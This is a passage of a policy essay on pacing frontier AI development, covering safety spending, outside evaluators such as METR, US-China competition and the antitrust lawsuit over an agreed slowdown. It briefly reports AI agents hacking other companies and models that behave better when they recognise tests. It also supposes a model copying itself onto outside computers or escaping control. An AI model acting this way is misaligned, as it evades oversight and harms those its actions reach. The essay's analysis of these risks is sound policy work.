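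A general slowdown can protect whoever is in front, so rivals may reasonably suspect that the leader wants one to preserve its lead. Rivals that suspect this will be less willing to join, even if they are just as worried about the risk.

### What the companies did next

Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic began working with evaluators that fall. At the end of September, both companies signed the White House Accord, which did not set a pace for AI development.

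The clearest attempt to slow down came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for a law and described first steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. The company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

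In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay could slow Anthropic's progress by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic delayed one training run and didn't stop its research. Its staff could keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run would start later but make better use of its compute. Such improvements can make up for most of a delay.

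The waiting period affects AI's contribution to research directly, and it applies to every new model. The project's estimates for several measures are as follows:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

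These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, which assume that the rules apply throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation, and Anthropic adopted the 14-day version as an experiment.

A plan for pacing has to specify what companies will slow. Delaying the next model sounds stricter than waiting two weeks before using it for research, but by these estimates it would slow AI progress much less. Under a vague commitment to pace, every company could believe it had kept its word while AI advanced about as fast as before.

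Anthropic's steps are also weak evidence about which game the companies are in. A company in an assurance game might act first to reassure its rivals, but a company that meant to race might also accept a delay that set it back only two or three days. The delay may have done more harm to Anthropic's sales or its reputation with investors, which would make it a more convincing signal. A stronger test would be whether rivals match the 14-day wait and each let someone check that they did.

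Anthropic's broader strategy is to stay near the front and use its position to pull other companies toward safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was skeptical of this strategy and argued that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. If rivals respond more to what Anthropic builds than to what it says about pacing, its public statements can't do much to change their expectations.

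### Rivals outside any plan

Even if every American developer joined a plan and kept to it, Chinese developers could still go faster, much as Italian appliance makers could ignore the French plans. Amodei wrote in September that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. He thought that if the companies slowed by more than that lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and endanger national security.

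If Chinese companies develop at a constant speed, American companies can delay their progress by at most the length of their lead before China catches up, whether they stop or slow down. Suppose the lead is nine months. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in 18 months, by which time they have made nine months' progress. If they go at three-quarters speed, China catches up in three years, by which time they have made 27 months' progress. In each case, they are nine months behind where they would have been at full speed.

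The lead isn't entirely fixed, however. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic attributed the democracies' large lead in compute to American technology, and Amodei wants to protect this lead with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Slowing the leader may also slow its followers, to the extent that they learn by copying its models. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its full speed, the United States could pause completely for 12 months before losing a nine-month lead.

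Lifland thinks even that falls far short of what is necessary. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement because the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Amodei seems to think that good choices within the US could make the risk very low, although his plan includes talks with China.

They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If one extra year of research would solve most of it, companies could do much of the work within a lead of about nine months. If it would take ten years, a purely American plan couldn't provide enough time even if every company fully complied.

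An agreement with China would face the same problem of trust as one between companies, but with higher stakes and less access for inspectors. Many Americans doubt that China would ever stop, so they see it much like the suspected fanatic in *Racing to Ruin*. Sacks made a version of this argument in September, and Berkowitz wrote that no one in China was having a similar change of heart. But if *Against racing to AGI* is right that racing provokes opponents to race, then China's speed depends partly on how fast American companies move.

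Amodei described several possible agreements between the United States and China, from easiest to hardest. The two countries could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". In September the White House took a much smaller step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

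The leading country could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries. It would also be hard to reconcile with export controls, which are meant to keep technology from China.

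Lifland would go further and pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's pause would be a much more convincing signal than a six-week delay to one training run, but it would also quickly shrink the American lead. If the United States began nine months ahead and paused for six months of unsuccessful talks, its lead would fall to three months.

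## Raising spending on safety

A slower race would give AI companies more time for safety research, but someone would still have to pay for it. French planners could raise investment in steel partly by persuading firms that customers would buy the steel. Much safety research has no customers, and its benefits go largely to rival companies and the public. A company can therefore know what everyone else plans to spend and still have a good reason to spend too little.

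### Why shared safety work goes unpaid

Suppose each of four companies could do one unit of safety work, such as developing a better way to catch models that deceive their testers. Each unit costs the company doing it 2 and, once the company publishes the results, is worth 1 to each of the four. The group gains 4 from work that costs 2, but the company that pays for it gains only 1. That company would lose 1 overall, so it doesn't do the work.

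A shared forecast doesn't change this. If a company learns that the other three will each do a unit, it gains 3 by doing nothing and 4 − 2 = 2 by doing its own unit. If it learns that nobody else will contribute, it gains 0 by doing nothing and loses 1 by doing a unit. Whatever the others do, it is better off by 1 if it does nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an accurate forecast would only confirm that nobody intends to contribute.

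A subsidy of 1 per unit lets a company break even, and a larger one makes the work profitable. An enforceable promise that all four companies will contribute also works, because each then pays 2 and receives 4. A tax can work too. If the government collects 0.5 from each company and buys one unit, each company has a net gain of 0.5. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

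Real companies differ in how much they gain. If the largest company valued a unit at 2.5, perhaps because it had the most to lose from an accident, it would do the work alone and the others would benefit for free. This may be one reason leading developers publish safety research. But people outside the industry benefit too, so even the best amount for the four companies is probably too low for everyone else.

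A forecast could help with a project that works only if every company contributes. Suppose the project is worth 3 to each of four companies, but only if all four pay 2. A company that expects the others to pay then gains 1 by joining, so this is an assurance game. But people cooperate much less when they don't know how much is needed, and nobody knows how much safety research would be enough for AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which contributions collapsed when the threshold for disaster was uncertain, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

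### Safety that pays for itself

Companies don't need a plan to get them to do safety work whose benefits they keep. A developer whose coding agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers, so it already has a reason to fix the agent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe.

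Accidents can also make safety worth paying for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. The next month, it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI presumably thought another such incident would cost it more.

A good reputation helps a company hire, too. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it. Reputation should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and much less well for research on whether a model would behave differently if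 it became powerful enough to escape control.

A plan should focus on work that helps every developer, such as better tests for dangerous behavior, and leave each company to make its own products reliable.

### What developers spend

Developers publish very little about their safety spending. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

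That share covers only research compute. Gan calculated from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If nearly all the rest went to research, safety's share of the total was about 4%. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. At 4%, safety compute would have cost about $400 million that quarter, if the week in July was typical.

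This is a lot of money, but the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 25% of all compute is about six times as much. Other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. The promised amount would not rise as OpenAI acquired more compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its compute grows at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 total is about 2% of the 2025 total. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research in 2024.

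### What a target could measure

A planner who wanted companies to spend more on safety would have to choose something to count, and companies could meet almost any target without doing much more for safety.

| Target | How a company could game it |
|---|---|
| Share of compute | Relabel capabilities research as safety research, or run large experiments that teach it little |
| Number of safety staff | Change the job titles of engineers who work mainly on products |
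| Money spent | Charge its safety team a high internal price for chips it already owns |
| Tests passed | Train models on the tests, or choose easy ones |

Even honest companies could disagree about what counts as safety spending. If OpenAI included its new monitoring, it might appear to spend far more on safety than Anthropic without doing any more research. A single target for "safety" would count monitoring and research equally, even though monitoring mainly protects the company that pays for it and the people its models might harm, while published research can help every developer.

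Compute is probably the easiest of these to audit. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip time of every computing job, along with details such as who ran it and on which model, and then publish the share that went to capabilities research. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to get around it. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than everything Anthropic spent on safety in that July week. Such an audit could show whether a company had reached 25%, but not whether it had moved from 4% to 6%.

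Measuring test results instead would reward success rather than effort. But Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment tests. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

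A target also needs to specify where the extra compute will come from. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Moving compute to safety delays new capabilities if it comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from serving customers, so companies could meet a safety target without slowing the race.

Gan also estimates what more safety compute might achieve, using the AI Futures Project's assumption of a 75% chance of losing control of AI over 18 months of very fast progress. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their services during that period, the company could raise safety's share of compute to nearly 15%. Using more of that compute early would cut the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk were lower. These results depend heavily on guesses about how productive safety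 research is. Gan assumes that half of what companies learn about safety requires no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

### The record of voluntary promises

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on public evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the study's cutoff date. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, where the average was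 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well but prefer not to disclose its methods, since thieves could use the information. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, but nobody knows how much of their safety work they would have done without the commitments.

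The commitments required very little spending on safety. The companies promised to advance safety research but didn't say by how much, so even a small research program could have met the commitment. The White House also created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

Twenty companies made stronger commitments around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

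In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores were low. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, but they also found many of the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, though Mengesha points out that Anthropic could lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Anthropic removed these unilateral commitments in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. A company that pauses alone takes all the losses but shares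 the benefit with everyone, like the company that pays for safety work in the example. Anthropic did delay a training run that November, but it no longer had a commitment from which its rivals could have predicted the delay.

Companies sometimes follow their own safety rules even when doing so disrupts their business. Voss reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of their work. Voluntary frameworks can affect what a company does, but a rival deciding how much to spend on safety has no guarantee that those frameworks will last.

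### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposes making such promises believable by embedding outside evaluators in the companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

Anthropic was the first to try this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI has said it will accept embedded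 evaluators too. The White House Accord commits its other signatories to some form of outside assessment, which could involve much less access.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show why access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

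Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do this review before the new arrangement and could see only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms let evaluators publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that this information could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers who couldn't see the evidence had to rely more on METR's judgment.

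The greater access did lead to an important finding in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Companies write these thresholds themselves, and Anthropic had updated this one since its previous risk report. An evaluator who checks only whether a company follows its rules could miss a change that makes the rules easier to follow.

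Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible. Rivals find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work. In the four-company example, a unit of safety work is worth 1 to each rival only if the rival can see the results and use them. Redactions may keep dangerous or commercially valuable information from spreading, but they can also leave the safety work useful only to the company that did it.

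Evaluators also need funding. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about what Anthropic spends on compute in 16 hours. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the companies they assess, so a company can't simply hire more of them. A government could instead charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself. American national banks already pay fees to the federal agency that supervises them.

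### Cheap compute and safety

Governments could use subsidies to raise safety spending, as the French state used credit to raise investment in steel. The subsidy in the four-company example pays only for safety work. If a government instead makes compute cheaper for any use, companies can use it to race.

Jensen and colleagues model companies that compete to build a powerful AI. Each company divides its compute between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. In their equations,

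performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a model safe as it becomes more capable. When the companies are identical, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

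Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Cheaper compute leads it to double the amount it uses for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its odds improve by 19% and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, its odds worsen by 16% and the chance falls to about 88%. A government that didn't know how quickly safety was getting harder wouldn't know whether its subsidy was helping.

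Subsidizing only the most careful company doesn't reliably work either. Its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and it may not be able to make up for the extra risk they create. Jensen and colleagues found that such a subsidy usually helps if the company takes the difficulty of safety much more seriously than its rivals do, but can do harm if it is only somewhat more careful. A subsidy large enough to put its rivals out of contention makes disaster very unlikely in their model, because the winner no longer has to hurry. But the model doesn't account for the chance that the winner would still want more capable AI as soon as possible, or for the other dangers of one company controlling the technology. The results also come from computer searches over many sets of assumptions, not from mathematical proofs.

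A better bargain might be to offer a discount on compute only to companies that commit to a certain level of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest this for future research, so their model doesn't show whether it would work. The bargain would resemble the letters in which French firms promised investments and ministries promised help, but the government would have to check a company's level of safety, which is much harder than inspecting a steel mill.

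Paying directly for safety work may be simpler. If Anthropic spent $400 million a quarter on safety compute and a 50% subsidy persuaded it to double that, subsidizing only the extra work would cost the government $200 million a quarter. But if officials couldn't distinguish new work from work the company would have done anyway, they would have to subsidize all $800 million, at a cost of $400 million. Funding specific projects on condition that companies publish the results would avoid some of this waste.

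### Preparing for a crisis together

Mengesha argues that companies also invest too little in preparing to respond together when prevention fails. If a model copied itself onto outside computers but couldn't yet improve itself, its developer, cloud companies, rival labs and the government might all need to act within hours, without ever having discussed who should do what. Planning would benefit everyone, but a company that kept staff and computers in reserve, or agreed to shut down a service in an emergency, would bear the cost itself. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger for action limits their freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators.

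Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans as a remedy. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and each company and government agency would file a plan stating what it would do in each one, what would trigger that response and what resources it would commit. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. This is perhaps the published proposal closest to an indicative plan for AI safety. It resembles the conditional plans that Meade proposed for uncertainty about the outside world, but it is more manageable because it covers only a short list of emergencies.

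Since companies might file impressive plans they did not intend to carry out, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public compute, government contracts or lighter regulation. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. In the four-company example, a company that breaks a promise to contribute saves 2 and loses 1 in benefits, so a bond of more than 1 would make it keep its word. Proving that the trigger had occurred would be difficult. Even with staff inside Anthropic, METR could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

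## Antitrust law and government backing

A bond that holds AI companies to their promises would resemble the deposits that cartels have used to punish members that produced more than they had agreed to. Indicative planning in general also resembles a cartel, because rival companies learn each other's building plans and form a shared idea of how much is enough. They can use this knowledge to avoid waste or to keep their product scarce.

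In the earlier example, customers spend $120 billion a year on data center capacity, however much companies build. If four companies build 3 gigawatts each, every company takes in $30 billion, spends $18 billion and makes a profit of $12 billion. If they agree to build only 2 gigawatts each, every company still takes in $30 billion but spends $12 billion, so its profit rises to $18 billion. Customers get 8 gigawatts instead of 12 for the same money, and the price of a gigawatt rises from $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

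Each company could then profit by secretly building more, so a cartel has to catch members that cheat. A planner who compares last year's reports with what each company built would catch them for the cartel. The cartel also has to keep out newcomers, who would otherwise supply the missing 4 gigawatts. The government may keep them out if it gives grid connections first to companies that take part in the plan.

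### Cartels and the French plans

Stephen Cohen found that French planning encouraged cartelization. In the *concerted economy*, the close partnership between officials and large firms, competitors met regularly to discuss investment. Officials also found it easier to bargain with a few big companies than with dozens of small ones. The British economist Andrew Shonfield, who admired much of French planning, described its growth in the 1950s as "an act of voluntary collusion" between senior officials and the managers of big business.

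A French decree of 1953 banned agreements that restricted competition, but exempted any agreement whose members could show that it promoted economic progress. The planners often wanted firms to merge or specialize, so an agreement that followed the plan had a good chance of being exempted.

French customers stood to lose the lower prices and better products that competition brings. A new steelmaker would have faced established rivals who had helped draft the industry's plan and knew the officials who influenced lending to the industry. It is much less clear how much customers actually lost, because price controls limited what a cartel could charge, larger mills may have cut costs, and imports gave buyers an alternative after 1959. AI companies face no price controls, and only a few of them can supply the most capable models.

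### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies, so Anthropic would not violate section 1 by deciding on its own to delay a model, even if it hoped that OpenAI would follow.

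Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, courts usually judge it under the *rule of reason*, which weighs its benefits to competition against its harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that companies can't defend them by showing good reasons or a lack of harm. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. A plan under which four companies promise to build 3 gigawatts each could fall into this category even if customers wanted exactly 12 gigawatts in total.

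Executives who violate antitrust law can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each overpaid by $1 a month for a year because companies had agreed to slow down, their losses would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies.

Courts are more lenient toward information exchanges, which can help companies compete. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s illustrate what makes an exchange dangerous.

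| | Hardwood lumber, 1921 | Maple flooring, 1925 | A compute plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's decision | Illegal | Lawful | No ruling yet |
| Figures | Each firm's sales, prices, stocks and expected output | Average costs, and totals for past sales and stocks | Total planned capacity by region |
| Period | Past and future | Past | Future |
| Who sees them | Mainly members | Members, buyers and the government | Everyone |

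The hardwood producers met frequently, and their association's statistician repeatedly warned them against overproduction. A French modernization commission for an industry with too many mills might have heard similar warnings. In a 1978 case about gypsum board, the Supreme Court said that the legality of an information exchange depends largely on the structure of the industry and the type of information. Some features of a compute plan would count in its favor, since it would publish only totals and make them available to everyone. But it would cover few companies and reveal their future plans, both of which make collusion easier.

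For many years, federal agencies' guidance was that they would normally not object to a health care survey if an independent party ran it, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. A forecast of what four cloud companies will build would not have met these conditions, because it covers fewer than five companies and concerns future plans.

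A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by making the survey compulsory. The US Energy Information Administration already requires power companies to report the generators they plan to build, and publishes the results plant by plant. A company that answers such a survey is obeying the government, and has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The same agency or another could run a similar survey for data centers. If the planned total were too high, the companies would revise their plans separately and the agency would repeat the survey. This would be slower than a meeting, but the companies would not have to decide together who should cut back.

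### A nod from the government

French firms could rely on the officials who had brought them together, but American companies can't safely do so. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it from depressing prices. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and encouraged it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions anyway in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). It said that even if officials had "winked at" the buying, only the procedure Congress had laid down could give the companies immunity.

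A president's invitation to the White House therefore gives AI companies little protection if they agree on a pace there. That president's Justice Department would probably not prosecute them, but federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so the next administration could still do so. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also sue without the president's permission.

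Companies have broad protection from antitrust liability when they ask the government to act. Under a doctrine from Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, rivals can lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic can jointly ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development, but the doctrine doesn't protect a private agreement between them to observe the limit before Congress passes it.

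### Felstead on an agreed pause

By late June 2026, the Anthropic Institute had published an essay on AI that can design its own successor. The essay said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against agreeing to a pause with other labs. In form, this is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and a court could treat it as a limit on output and hold it per se illegal.

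The antitrust risk depends on the design. Felstead examined versions of the pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which a dangerous test result leads developers to stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead thought this more defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

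The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to challenge in court. Companies in an assurance game need commitments, notice of what their rivals are doing, verification and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use any of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Avoiding per se treatment might not be enough either. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepted that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. A pause that begins with a failed test is also much narrower than a ban on bidding across a whole profession. But a company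 would have to spend years in court to find out whether these differences mattered.

The Justice Department has challenged an alleged agreement to slow technology before. In 1969 it accused the largest American car makers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt. The alleged delay made cars more harmful, whereas an AI pause is meant to make AI safer, but the case shows why officials are wary of rivals who cooperate on safety.

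### The lawsuit over pacing

On September 18, 2026, six days after the heads of the leading labs publicly endorsed pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

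The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, rests almost entirely on public statements, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

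Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. This gives companies a reason not to ask publicly whether cooperation is legal.

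The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking for regulation.

Public statements can lead to antitrust action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to tell a rival how they could end a price war. The Valassis executive gave specific terms, whereas none of the AI executives said how much they would slow down or when. The plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that the statements amount to an agreement, since similar behavior by rivals isn't enough, and show that they suffered a loss. Lehane's remark may help them more than the essays do, because it suggests private discussions. However, companies can work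 together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them. His position and Altman's are easier to reconcile than they seem, because existing law probably lets companies accept outside evaluators and publish safety research, but they may not be allowed to agree on how fast to train models.

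Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, rather than a narrow waiver, that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the bid "moat-digging". David Sacks also offered no antitrust protection when he challenged the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history.

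Critics of big technology companies reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

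An exemption could serve the incumbents. Companies that are ahead could agree to a pace that preserves their lead, and a smaller rival would have to accept it or look reckless. The companies' request for outside verification doesn't rule this out, because a cartel would welcome verification too. It would be more reassuring if a public body set the pace, smaller developers had a say in it, and the exemption expired unless Congress renewed it.

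### The National Recovery Administration

The United States has tried something like this on a much larger scale. In June 1933, during the Great Depression, Congress let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the president approved a code, it had the force of law, and companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust suits. The National Recovery Administration (NRA) approved more than 500 codes in under two years.

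The codes set minimum wages and maximum hours, but many also restricted competition. Cotton mills could run their machines for only two 40-hour shifts a week, so a mill with orders for a third shift had to turn some away. Ice makers needed permission to add capacity. Other codes banned sales below cost, which set a minimum price and let an industry argue about what "cost" meant.

Small firms complained that their larger rivals had written the codes, and in 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow agreed with many of them. Violations also became widespread once companies saw how weakly the government enforced the codes. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the system in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business, partly because Congress had given the president and industry almost unlimited power to make law.

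Economists disagree about whether the National Recovery Administration (NRA) harmed the economy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian estimated that New Deal policies restricting competition account for about 60% of the gap in the later 1930s between output and its earlier trend. Gauti Eggertsson argued that the NRA helped the recovery by stopping prices from falling. Neither argument applies directly to AI, but small firms' complaints about the NRA do. An antitrust exemption for AI would also have to define permitted agreements much more clearly than the 1933 law did.

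### Legal routes for a plan

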